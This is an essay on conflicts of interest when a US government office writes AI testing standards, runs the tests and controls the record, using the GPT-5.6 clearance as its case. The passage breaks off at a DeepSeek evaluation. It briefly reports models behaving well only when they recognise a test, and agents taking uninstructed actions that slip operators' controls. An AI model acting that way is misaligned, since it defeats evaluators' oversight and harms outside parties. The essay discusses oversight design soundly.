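# Conflicts of interest when one government body sets the rules for AI evaluations, runs them and controls the record

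## The five roles in a government test of an AI model

Since 2023, several governments have set up offices that test advanced AI models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. They test whether a model could help someone cause harm, for instance by finding software flaws for an attacker or helping to make a chemical weapon. Developers also run such tests and publish some of the results. Government tests matter in a different way because officials may act on them and the public has few other ways to check what companies report about their own products.

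Some of these offices do more than test. The American one also writes testing guidelines and holds the results. An office that does several of these jobs may have a conflict of interest, meaning a stake of its own (in its reputation, its budget or another mission) that could bias a judgement the public trusts it to make. Finding where that could happen requires separating a government test into its roles.

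### Evaluations, audits and roles

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, with a reported result. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra scored 91.9% on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government*. That score alone is not enough to judge whether the model is acceptable. An audit is a check of a developer's model or practices against stated criteria. For example, OpenAI says the model stays below a risk threshold it calls "Cyber Critical". An outsider who checked that claim would be doing an audit, and would probably need evaluations to do it.

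A government test involves five roles. Rule-setting means deciding what to test, which method to use and what threshold to apply, and it includes choosing the experts who advise on those questions. In the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the researcher Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an AI agent (a system that carries out a task in many steps without human prompting) that books a flight. Older methods checked only whether the agent had booked the right flight. An agent can pass that check and still make a huge mistake along the way, which would be caught only by examining every step. Whoever picks the method therefore decides in advance which failures the test can reveal.

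Commissioning means choosing a model to test, who will run the test, what access they will have and who will pay for it. Testing means running the evaluation and writing up the result. Deciding means acting on the result, for example by approving, delaying or blocking a model. Record-keeping means holding the results and choosing what to publish, when and in what form.

One body often holds several roles. The Associated Press points to the US road safety agency, which crashes cars with dummies inside, analyses and publishes the data, and sets the national safety standards. But anyone can buy the same car and crash it, and American insurers run a laboratory that does. Before release, a new AI model exists only on computers that its developer controls, so an independent test is much harder to arrange.

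### GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026

GPT-5.6 passed through all five roles in a few weeks, with different hands on each.

The rules were the least finished part of the test. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026), which gave a group of agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, would determine the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. GPT-5.6 arrived before any of this was ready, and The Decoder noted that binding release standards still did not exist when the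 model received its clearance. The White House finished its testing framework around the start of August and, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, has kept it confidential.

The White House and, formally, OpenAI commissioned the test. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to delay the launch, according to a report in The Information cited in The Tech Portal's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout delayed amid US national security review* (2026). OpenAI had already shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities. On June 26 it announced a limited release to vetted partners, whose details it shared with the authorities. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing but said, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", according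 to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. The order had described a voluntary check, but The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* calls what OpenAI got "a government-managed access list".

A small unit of the Commerce Department, now called CAISSI, did the testing. Outlook Business' *US Gives Green Light to OpenAI's GPT-5.6* reports that the unit ran additional tests and that OpenAI sent specialists to Washington to answer technical questions. Commerce officials then authorised the wide release. The legal force of that authorisation is unclear, since the June order expressly creates no licensing or permit requirement.

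The remaining role was keeping the record. OpenAI published a system card, a developer's own document on how a model behaved in testing. The card describes more than 700,000 hours of computing time spent on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that defeat a model's safeguards, and mentions work by external testers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the card lists several vulnerabilities found by the British government's institute and none found by CAISI, its American counterpart. CAISI published no assessment of its own because the administration had stopped such reports in June.

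### CAISSI

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the government created after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It was and still is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The institute's original task was to develop "testing, evaluations and guidelines", according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. So one office was already responsible for both rule-setting and testing before the present administration.

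In June 2025 the Commerce Department relaunched the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In the announcement, quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, the department complained of "censorship and regulations" in the guise of national security and promised that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." The new centre would both evaluate and "enhance" American innovation. It got its latest name in autumn 2026, after an executive order told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The centre's work changed less than its name. Transformer's sources said in mid-2026 that it was still doing the model testing and research it had done under Biden.

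The office is small, with a budget that the Associated Press puts at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer puts it at about $15 million for 2026 by including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. On that count, the British institute has almost six times the money, and it also has more than three times the staff. A bill before the House of Representatives would raise the budget to $20 million.

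In April 2026 the White House removed CAISSI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report, again from The Information, that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to co-manage the centre six months earlier. Kratsios and Cairncross run the two offices that reportedly asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. If these accounts are right, the people who ask for a test also manage the people who carry it out. The accounts rely on unnamed officials, though two former officials separately told the Associated Press of an informal reporting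 line to the White House.

CAISI gets access to models by agreement. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum that let it see major new models before and after release, do joint research on them and suggest safety improvements. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in 2026. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that CAISI had also renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives. In May the Commerce Department took the section of its website about the three new agreements offline without explanation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the 2024 agreements did not provide for telling the public about tests and did not cover every leading developer.

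### The mandate, item by item

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists six tasks, most of which fit one or two of the roles.

1. CAISSI develops guidelines and best practices on the security of AI systems and helps industry write voluntary standards. This is rule-setting. In autumn 2026, for example, it wrote ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents slip their operators' controls. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* names the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA as co-developers and mentions feedback from a task group of NIST's own consortium. A draft on measuring "uplift", roughly how much a model improves what a person can do, is open for comment until February 22, 2027, according to NIST.
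2. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, which is commissioning, and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, which is testing. The same item tells it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Somebody above CAISSI has thus already done part of the rule-setting.
3. It assesses the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign ones and the state of international competition. This is testing, with some market analysis attached. One product is an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.
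4. It looks for security vulnerabilities and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors and other covert behaviour. This is testing again. No matching item directs it to look for covert behaviour in American models.
5. It works with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies to develop evaluation methods and to run evaluations. That is rule-setting and testing, shared.
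6. It represents American interests abroad, guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and works with NIST staff to secure US dominance of international standards. The part about standards is rule-setting on an international stage. The rest is advocacy, and belongs to none of the five roles.

The sixth item deserves attention although it comes last on the list. In slides prepared in March, NIST (2026) lists shaping the international environment to support the adoption of American AI as one of the centre's focus areas. The office that tests American models for danger is therefore also supposed to support their adoption abroad.

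The list in CAISI's mandate includes neither deciding nor record-keeping, although an office that runs a test and writes it up will naturally hold the result. Nothing in the list requires CAISI to publish anything, so the mandate did not protect the model assessments when the administration halted them, though guidance documents have continued to appear.

### A testing body without a regulator's powers

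A regulator in the strict sense can compel or forbid, but CAISI cannot force a developer to hand over a model and cannot keep one off the market. Transformer's article reports that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to the centre.

CAISSI's internal arrangements matter because others can restrict a model, and they may use what CAISSI tells them. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISSI, cleared GPT-5.6 after CAISSI's tests. Earlier that June, the same department had restricted access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, when the government ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals. A developer that had seen this happen to a competitor would have good reason to volunteer for testing. CAISSI's guidelines are also voluntary, but they help define what a competent test looks like, including the tests CAISSI runs itself, which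 few outsiders have the access to repeat.

There is evidence on the other side. In the Anthropic case, the centre seems to have tested a model days before it went offline, and its head reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. According to Transformer, this made little difference to the outcome, which resulted from a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. If that is typical, a bias inside CAISSI would do limited harm, since few people heed it. The GPT-5.6 case looks different, but the public knows only that approval followed the tests, not whether the results influenced anyone. The planned move to the White House would bring the testers closer to the decision-makers, so their findings, and any bias in them, will probably count for more than they did in June.

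The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises the same worry about the NSA's part in the voluntary framework. It objects that one director both sets the standard and determines which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. This objection applies whether or not the director has the power to license models.

### The British and European bodies

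The UK AI Security Institute is the British government's main office for advanced AI, and it tests models with the developers' cooperation. Like CAISI, it has no regulatory powers, but it appears to have more influence within its own government.

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. It is the only one of the three with a regulator's powers, because the Act allows the Commission to evaluate a model and fine its developer.

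| Role | CAISSI (US) | AI Security Institute (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-setting | Yes, through voluntary guidelines and its own test methods; the NSA sets the classified cyber threshold | In part: its own test methods, no binding standards | Yes, through guidance and a code of practice under the AI Act |
| Commissioning | Shared with developers and the White House | Shared with developers | Yes |
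| Testing | Yes | Yes | Yes, itself or through experts it appoints |
| Deciding | No; the Commerce Department and the White House decide | No | Yes, as part of the Commission |
| Record-keeping | Holds results; the administration controls publication of model assessments | Yes, within its agreements with developers | Yes, within the Act's confidentiality rules |

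## What counts as a conflict of interest in a public body

### Primary and secondary interests

Much of the thinking about conflicts of interest comes from medicine, where many doctors and researchers have financial ties to the companies whose products they prescribe or study. In 1993 Dennis Thompson, an ethicist at Harvard, gave a definition that others still build on. A professional's primary interest is whatever the job exists to serve, such as a patient's health or the validity of research. The professional also has secondary interests, such as earning money. A conflict of interest exists, in the wording that Psychiatric Times quotes, under conditions where judgement about the primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced" by a secondary one.

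The word "tends" can make the definition too narrow. Psychiatric Times takes it to mean that the influence is more likely than not, so a doctor whom a drug company's gifts would sway one time in three would have no conflict. An American committee changed the wording in the Institute of Medicine's *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (2009). Its chapter of definitions, the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, refers to circumstances that create "a risk" of undue influence. Under that wording, a conflict exists whether or not anyone gives in to it, so telling officials that they have one describes their situation without accusing them of wrongdoing.

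Most secondary interests are legitimate. The committee's examples include professional advancement, recognition and favours to colleagues, and it objects to them only when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision. It concentrates on money because money is easier to count and therefore to regulate, though not necessarily more corrupting. The US Office of Research Integrity holds that non-financial conflicts "permeate the culture of academic research". The Online Ethics Center's *Conflicts of Interest* warns that unintentional bias can be a worse threat than deliberate misconduct, because biased researchers do not know that their behaviour has changed.

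### From persons to institutions

The Institute of Medicine limits institutional conflicts of interest to cases where the financial interests of an institution, or of its senior officials, put its main purposes at risk. A standard case is a university that owns shares in a company while its staff test the company's drug. A government testing office normally owns no such shares, so this definition would miss almost all the conflicts such an office might have.

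For a public body, the definition has to be wider and cover any stake of its own that could bias its judgement, including its reputation, budget and other missions. Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, gives a reason to think these stakes matter. Governments rarely tie officials' pay to results, so hopes of promotion, re-election or a later job in industry provide much of the motivation that bonuses provide in a company.

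Under the wider definition, every organisation might seem to have a constant conflict of interest, because every organisation wants a good reputation. The committee's criteria help distinguish serious conflicts from minor ones. They include the size of the secondary interest, how much discretion the institution has, whether it answers to anyone, and how much harm a skewed decision could do. CAISSI has a lot of discretion because it chooses many of its own methods, and little accountability because few outsiders see its results. A skewed decision could do serious harm because CAISSI tests for things like help with chemical weapons. The size of its secondary interest is less clear, and much of the argument below depends on it.

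Institutional conflicts are also harder to police than personal ones. A university can ask people with no stake in a professor's shareholdings to review them. When the university itself has the stake, its senior officers may benefit from the arrangement they would be reviewing, so the committee wanted the governing board to take charge of the review. In a survey cited by the Institute of Medicine, only 38% of the American medical schools and hospitals that replied had a policy on their own financial interests.

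A public body can have a conflict of interest even if nobody in it has bad motives. Thompson's *Two Concepts of Corruption* distinguishes individual corruption, in which an official does a favour in return for a private benefit, from institutional corruption, in which an institution gains something useful to its own work in a way that undermines its purpose. According to *Theories of Institutional Corruption*, the people involved in the institutional kind act in their official roles and without corrupt motives. An official who holds back an awkward test result to protect the credibility of the testing programme may sincerely believe that this serves the public.

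### Problems that look similar

Several other problems can produce the same bad report. They call for different remedies, so it is worth keeping them apart.

In regulatory capture, an outside interest steers the regulator. According to Tirole, this happens because an agency knows more than the ministers it answers to and can slant what it tells them in an industry's favour. In his example, an administration lets a contractor with low costs keep charging a high price. A body with a conflict of interest over its own standards is instead protecting itself, and may do so against the industry's wishes, for example by defending a needlessly strict test.

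A dual mandate gives one body two legitimate duties that can clash. The National Academies calls this a conflict of obligation and gives the example of a doctor whose patient has a contagious disease. The doctor has a duty to keep the patient's confidence and a duty to protect other people, and neither clearly comes first. Tirole mentions a government example, the US Environmental Protection Agency, which has to curb pollution at a reasonable cost to industry. CAISSI's duties to test American models and to promote American AI abroad look like a dual mandate too. But the only proper purpose of a test report is to be accurate, so the promotional duty is a secondary interest for whoever writes one, and the dual mandate creates a conflict of interest.

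Political interference differs from a conflict of interest because it comes from above the body rather than from its staff's own stake. In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISSI from publishing its assessments of models. If the staff wanted to publish, their own stake doesn't explain why the assessments were withheld. Outsiders find the two causes hard to distinguish, because the assessments go unpublished whether the staff welcome the order or resent it.

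Testers can make mistakes without having a conflict of interest. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, had four business days with a version of OpenAI's Astra, although a standard that several evaluators have adopted says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. An honest tester with so little time will miss things. But honest mistakes should sometimes favor the tester's own method and sometimes count against it, so a run of mistakes that all favored it would suggest a conflict.

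Concentration of power can be a problem even without a conflict of interest. The Federation of American Scientists' objection to the NSA director's double role would hold even if the director had no stake in whether the threshold looked right.

### The argument in four premises

The case against letting one body write the standards, run the tests and keep the record has four premises.

1. A body has a stake in its own standards looking sound.
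2. Testing can show that they are unsound.
3. Whoever controls the record can hide this.
4. Outsiders cannot correct what they cannot see.

If all four premises are true, there is a risk, though not a certainty, that bad standards will last longer than they should. Each premise can be disputed.

The first premise seems weak for a voluntary draft but fairly strong for a method that officials have already relied on. Testers are scientists, who can win credit by finding faults, and NIST issues guidelines as drafts and asks for criticism, so it expects to revise them. But an agency's stake in a standard grows once somebody has acted on it. If CAISSI's methods helped to clear GPT-5.6 and later turned out to miss some danger, that discovery would embarrass both CAISSI and the Commerce officials who authorised the release. CAISSI also has a budget to defend, and the House bill to increase it gives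 the centre a reason to look reliable.

One objection to the second premise is that a pass or a fail is information about the model, not the standard. That is true of a bare score, but testers also see how the model reached it. In Sayash Kapoor's flight-booking example, the record of each step can expose a fault in the method. The record can also expose a fault when a model behaves well only because it has recognised the test. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by NPR, fears that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when models believe that nobody is watching.

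Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" methods of modelling risk without defining them, and that experts have not agreed on what they are. Without an agreed yardstick, a test will seldom prove a standard unsound. More often it will produce evidence that a tester could read either way, and a stake in the outcome can most easily influence the tester's judgement in those cases.

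The third premise needs qualifying, because nobody has sole control of the record. Developers keep their own results, and the British institute tests some of the same models, which limits what CAISI could hide. But developers have reason to complain about a needlessly harsh test they failed, not a lenient one they passed. The British institute can contradict CAISI only on models it has tested itself, and it too publishes under agreements with developers. A tester can also bias the record without suppressing anything. The Online Ethics Center lists the selection of data, the statistical methods and the presentation of results as places where bias can enter unnoticed.

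The third premise needs correcting in the American case, because the administration currently decides whether to publish CAISSI's assessments. The conflict still exists, but higher in the government. The Commerce Department cleared GPT-5.6 and houses an office whose job includes promoting American AI, so it has its own reasons to want a test method to look sound.

One objection to the fourth premise is that outsiders can see consequences even when they cannot see reports. If a standard misses a danger, harm may follow, and anyone can test a model once it is on sale. The committee on medical conflicts answered the same objection about doctors by pointing out that people competent to judge a decision may be unable to do so until after the damage. Testing before release is supposed to prevent that delay.

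A better objection is that some secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of how a model helped to attack a power grid would be useful to attackers. But the outsiders who check a record need not be the general public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes auditors who read confidential material and publish conclusions that others can rely on. The fourth premise holds only for outsiders without access, so the argument would mostly not apply to a body that let qualified outsiders read its full record, even if that body still wrote the standards and ran the tests.

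### Two identical reports

Suppose two units test the same model by the same method and publish identical reports concluding that the method is sound. Unit A wrote the method and unit B did not. Should a reader trust the reports equally?

Few readers of an evaluation report can rerun the tests and inspect every transcript. For the rest, the report's value depends on how likely its writers would have been to publish it if the facts had been different. Another view is that it doesn't matter who wrote a report, because the text is the same. The National Academies gives the medical version of this view as "Judge my decision" and not "my financial interests". That view would be correct for a reader who could make those checks.

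The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a reader at first thinks the method is equally likely to be sound or flawed, and expects the two units to behave as follows.

| | Unit A (wrote the method) | Unit B (did not) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reporting "sound" if the method is sound | 99% | 95% |
| Chance of reporting "sound" if the method is flawed | 50% | 20% |
| Reader's confidence that it is sound, after a report of "sound" | 66% | 83% |
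| Reader's confidence that it is flawed, after a report of "flawed" | 98% | 94% |

The third row is the first figure divided by the sum of the first two, so for unit A it is 99 / (99 + 50). The same praise is weaker evidence when it comes from the unit that wrote the method. An admission of failure from that unit is slightly stronger evidence, since it goes against its interest.

The definition passes this test. A conflict of interest affects how much readers should believe either report if they cannot check it, but it does not imply that a report is false because of who wrote it.

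The definition cannot settle whether a stake reduces accuracy more than expertise increases it, which is a question of fact. The people who wrote a method may understand its weaknesses best. In the example, if that knowledge cut unit A's rate of wrongly reporting "sound" from 50% to 15%, its "sound" verdicts would be correct more often than unit B's (87% against 83%).

### Three economic models

Economists have modelled how to divide jobs among people who have their own interests. Three of these models apply to a testing office, and each describes a different failure.

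Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them well. Their leading example is paying teachers based on pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the exam and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

A two-task version of their model goes like this. A worker gives attention t₁ to the first task and t₂ to the second. The employer sees a noisy measure of each and pays a fixed wage β plus a bonus rate, α₁ or α₂, on each measure. In money terms, the worker's position is

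β + α₁t₁ + α₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂) − ½r(α₁²σ₁² + α₂²σ₂²)

Here C is the cost of effort, r is how much the worker dislikes risk, and σ₁² and σ₂² are the noise in the two measures. If the second task is very hard to measure, a bonus on it would make pay depend largely on chance, so the employer sets that bonus, α₂, close to zero. But the cost of effort depends only on total effort across both tasks, so any bonus on the first task then draws effort away from the second. The employer may do best to pay a flat wage with no bonus.

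The other remedy is to redesign the jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. The guidelines a testing office has published and the models it has tested are easy to count, but its candour about the faults of its own guidelines is hard to measure. That candour will suffer if one team does everything. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that the harder the main work is to measure, the more tightly the employer should restrict side activities, which counts against giving a testing office a promotional mission.

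The model assumes that bonuses rise in proportion to measured output, that measurement errors follow a bell curve, and that attention to one task takes attention away from another. Civil servants seldom earn such bonuses, so the model applies to them only if career prospects work in a similar way. It also explains neglect better than concealment, because a worker in the model spends too little time on the second task but never hides a result.

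The second model, from Laffont and Martimort's *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999), is about concealment. It assumes that regulators are self-interested and learn things about a firm that the government does not know. A regulator can then offer to keep quiet in return for a favour from the firm. To prevent this, the government has to make honesty at least as attractive as the deal, which is expensive. If two regulators each monitor part of the firm, each has less discretion to abuse, and competition between them makes deals cheaper to prevent.

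This model is about capture, so it supports dividing the roles for a different reason than the four premises do. It also assumes that the two regulators act independently, but in government they may share a minister. *Corruption and optimal regulation under common agency* (Hemsley, 2016) describes separation as a trade-off that is worthwhile when the regulated projects are large. Frontier AI models probably count as large, though nobody seems to have calibrated this kind of regulatory model to them.

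The third model, about who looks for bad news, appears in *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999), though Tirole had already worked through the idea in his 1993 paper. In the model, there is evidence for a cause A and for an opposing cause B. Searching for either costs an investigator K and succeeds with probability x. If only one side's evidence turns up, that side wins. If both or neither turn up, nothing changes. The investigator's reward depends only on the final decision, because the quality of a search is hard to measure.

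Suppose x, the chance that a search succeeds, is 0.6, and the bonus is the same for a decision in either direction. An investigator who searches only for A gets a decision, and the bonus, 60% of the time. Searching for B as well costs another K and lowers that chance to 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%, because the findings cancel out if both turn up. The investigator therefore stops after one search, and Tirole shows that the same happens whenever x is above one half. The solution is to hire two advocates and pay each only when their own side wins. If both search, each wins with probability x(1 − x), so a prize of K/[x(1 − x)] just covers the cost of the search.

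For AI tests, the two causes would be that the standard is sound and that it is flawed. The unit that wrote the standard will search well for evidence that it is sound, so the model is a reason to pay somebody else to search for evidence that it is flawed.

Tirole's argument for opposing advocates assumes that an employer cannot pay directly for each piece of evidence, since otherwise one investigator would be enough, and that whoever decides uses the evidence well. Advocates may hide findings that hurt their own side, so a government may do nothing because one side has hidden evidence and the other has found none. A lone investigator is also tempted to suppress evidence, by discarding one of two conflicting findings to look decisive. Opposing advocates therefore help most when both can see the raw results, which private critics of a government test currently cannot.

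### When the developer chooses and pays the evaluator

The better-known conflict of interest in AI testing arises from private evaluators' ties to developers. A developer typically decides which outside evaluator sees an unreleased model, for how long and on what terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". METR, a prominent non-profit evaluator, says it takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and its free use of computing give it reasons to stay on cordial terms with them. Accenture, the consulting firm whose evaluators will work inside Anthropic, has a separate business promoting the adoption of Anthropic's tools.

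An evaluator who depends on the developer has a reason to judge the model leniently, while a government office that tests with its own standard has a reason to overlook flaws in that standard. If the standard is too lenient, nobody involved has much reason to say so.

The most natural remedy for the first conflict can create the second. If Congress transferred the choice of evaluator from developers to CAISSI, CAISSI would have to decide who is qualified, which methods count and what a good report contains. Evaluators would then depend for work on the body that sets the rules instead of on the developer, and reporting that CAISSI's method missed some danger would put an evaluator's next assignment at risk.

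Ending government testing can also create conflicts of interest. If the government only wrote standards, private evaluators would fill the gap, and developers would choose and pay them unless somebody arranged another source of money. A common fund that paid evaluators without letting developers pick them would make evaluators less dependent on developers, but somebody would still have to run the fund.

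Brundage and colleagues propose several measures to avoid this circularity: disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between industry and auditing. They would also have a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, under standards that the government approves. These measures would reduce developers' influence over auditors. But an auditor whose accreditation depended on such a body would still have some reason not to criticise its standards, though perhaps less than an auditor whose next contract depended on that body.

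CAISSI already has both conflicts to some degree. It is publicly funded, so no developer pays for its judgement. But it gets access to unreleased models only with the developers' consent, so, like METR, it has a reason to keep them content. It also has a reason to protect its own methods.

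## When the body that writes the standard also runs the test

A testing office that also sets the rules can favour a result without publishing false numbers, by leaning towards the dangers, tasks, comparison models and pass marks that suit it.

### How the rules can tilt a result

A testing office mostly finds the dangers it looks for. CAISI has put the same questions to Chinese and American models to see how often they repeat the Chinese Communist Party's claims, but it has reported no matching test for the American government's claims. Its mandate explains the gap, because it directs the centre to look for foreign influence in adversaries' systems. But a reader who saw only the results might assume that American models had also been tested for political slant toward their own government and had shown none.

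The choice of benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) leaves even more room for discretion. In an invented example, an office compares two models on six benchmarks, three that it always uses and three that it picks from a longer list.

| Benchmark (invented scores, % of tasks solved) | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (both suites) | 90 | 92 |
| Science questions (both suites) | 85 | 86 |
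| General knowledge (both suites) | 88 | 87 |
| Finding software flaws (suite 1) | 70 | 52 |
| Repairing code (suite 1) | 75 | 65 |
| Operating a computer (suite 1) | 60 | 50 |
| Competition mathematics (suite 2) | 70 | 82 |
| Translation (suite 2) | 80 | 84 |
| Long documents (suite 2) | 73 | 85 |
| **Average, suite 1** | **78** | **72** |
| **Average, suite 2** | **81** | **86** |

Model X wins by six points on suite 1 and loses by five on suite 2. Every score is accurate, and the office could defend either suite, one as a test of practical computer work and the other as a test of reasoning and reading. If the office has seen the scores before choosing a suite, it can pick the winner. Committing to a suite in advance only partly helps, because anyone who follows the field knows roughly which models are good at what.

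The choice of competitor has a similar effect. A model can look more expensive next to a small, cheap competitor than next to a large one, and readers won't learn from a headline that calls the two models "comparable" that someone chose which competitor to use.

Thresholds are harder to defend than benchmarks because often no fact settles where they should be. Americans have argued for decades over a similar question, where to set the achievement levels in national school tests. Suppose a model gives useful answers to 12% of dangerous requests. It passes under a limit of 15% and fails under a limit of 10%. An office that sets the limit after seeing a first score knows whether the model will pass.

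Advisers influence all of these choices. An office can shape their advice without telling them what to recommend, by choosing experts whose views it already knows. It also can't easily exclude the people who build the systems, because they know the most about them. The European Commission faced a version of this problem when it chose outside experts to draft its code of practice.

Finally, an office's stake in its own methods can make it slow to report that one has failed, and reputation may not be the only reason. CAISI uses about 15 benchmarks to place 35 models on a single scale of capability, so a fault in one benchmark would also shift results it had published long before. CAISI does disclose smaller problems, which are easier to admit. For example, it notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known test of fixing software bugs, tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores,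 and it suggests why.

### The experts NIST convenes

Much of NIST's outside advice comes through its AI Consortium, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium and brought together more than 280 organisations. In May 2026 NIST renamed it and widened its aims to include promoting the use of American companies' AI. The group that helps work out how to measure AI therefore has a promotional role, as CAISI does under its mandate.

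Any organisation, domestic or foreign, that can contribute expertise, products, data or models may apply to join NIST's AI consortium, but individuals may not, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*. NIST screens the applicants, and those it selects normally sign a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract for joint work between a federal laboratory and outsiders. VentureBeat's *White House touts new AI safety consortium* reported that members of the original consortium also paid $1,000 a year. NIST has sole discretion over who takes part in research related to national security, according to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider*.

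In May NIST listed six task groups. One writes "zero drafts", early versions of testing standards that NIST passes to private standards bodies. The others look for gaps in evaluation methods, design templates for documenting models, build tools for assessing AI's risks, study the weaknesses of language models in intelligence analysis, and share methods for measuring chemical and biological risks. Companies in these groups can help develop the methods that will later be used to test their products. That is normal in standards work, and a group without them would probably write worse standards.

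The limits on what members may say are less usual. A member may describe its part in the consortium only in a paragraph that NIST supplies, and it may repost news about the consortium only if NIST published it first. Members send NIST drafts of outside pieces, such as op-eds, for clearance. Some of these limits are reasonable, because companies would otherwise be tempted to advertise membership as a government seal of approval, and the supplied paragraph includes a statement that NIST endorses no product. The rules seem to cover only statements about the consortium, so a member could presumably still criticise a benchmark that NIST had published. But the members best placed to notice a task group accepting a weak method would need permission to describe how it happened.

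Task Group 8, which was not on the May list, shows how the advice reaches a finished document. It gave feedback on the ten voluntary practices that CAISSI published with the NSA and CISA on October 16, 2026, for developers who train or test agents. The practices concern "control incidents", which, according to the National Law Review, are significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's rules or security measures. If an attacker tricked the agent, the agencies count the action as instructed, so it falls outside the definition. The practices include giving agents as little access as possible, monitoring them at several levels, keeping the evidence, restarting only after checking that containment works, and voluntarily reporting incidents to CAISSI and the NSA.

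Task Group 8 deals with agents' capabilities, monitoring and containment. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes the group's intended members as organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents. ExecutiveGov reports that the practices also draw on CAISSI's own experience of testing frontier models. Both the testers and organisations that the rules are meant for therefore contributed to the rules.

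The published accounts don't record what the members asked for or what CAISSI changed, so outsiders can't tell whether the developers softened the text. It doesn't look especially soft, though. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the text recommends independent external auditors and advises developers to start a training run only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk.

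A sharper complaint is that the outside parties harmed by AI agents were missing from the group that wrote the document. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, by an executive at the security company Mitiga, counts about 30 incidents that four American developers disclosed between July and October, roughly half of which reached an outside party, such as the Australian Medicare portal. None of those victims was training or evaluating an agent, so the document isn't written for them. The executive sells security services and so has an interest in a wider scope, and the complaint is slightly overstated, since the practices do ask developers to notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised. Still, a group of developers and evaluators would naturally define the problem as one that developers have.

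### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

The best-documented case of CAISI both choosing and running the tests is its evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that makes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed the centre to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. CAISI published this one on September 30, 2025, and Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) called it the first comprehensive comparison by a government agency of DeepSeek with leading American models.

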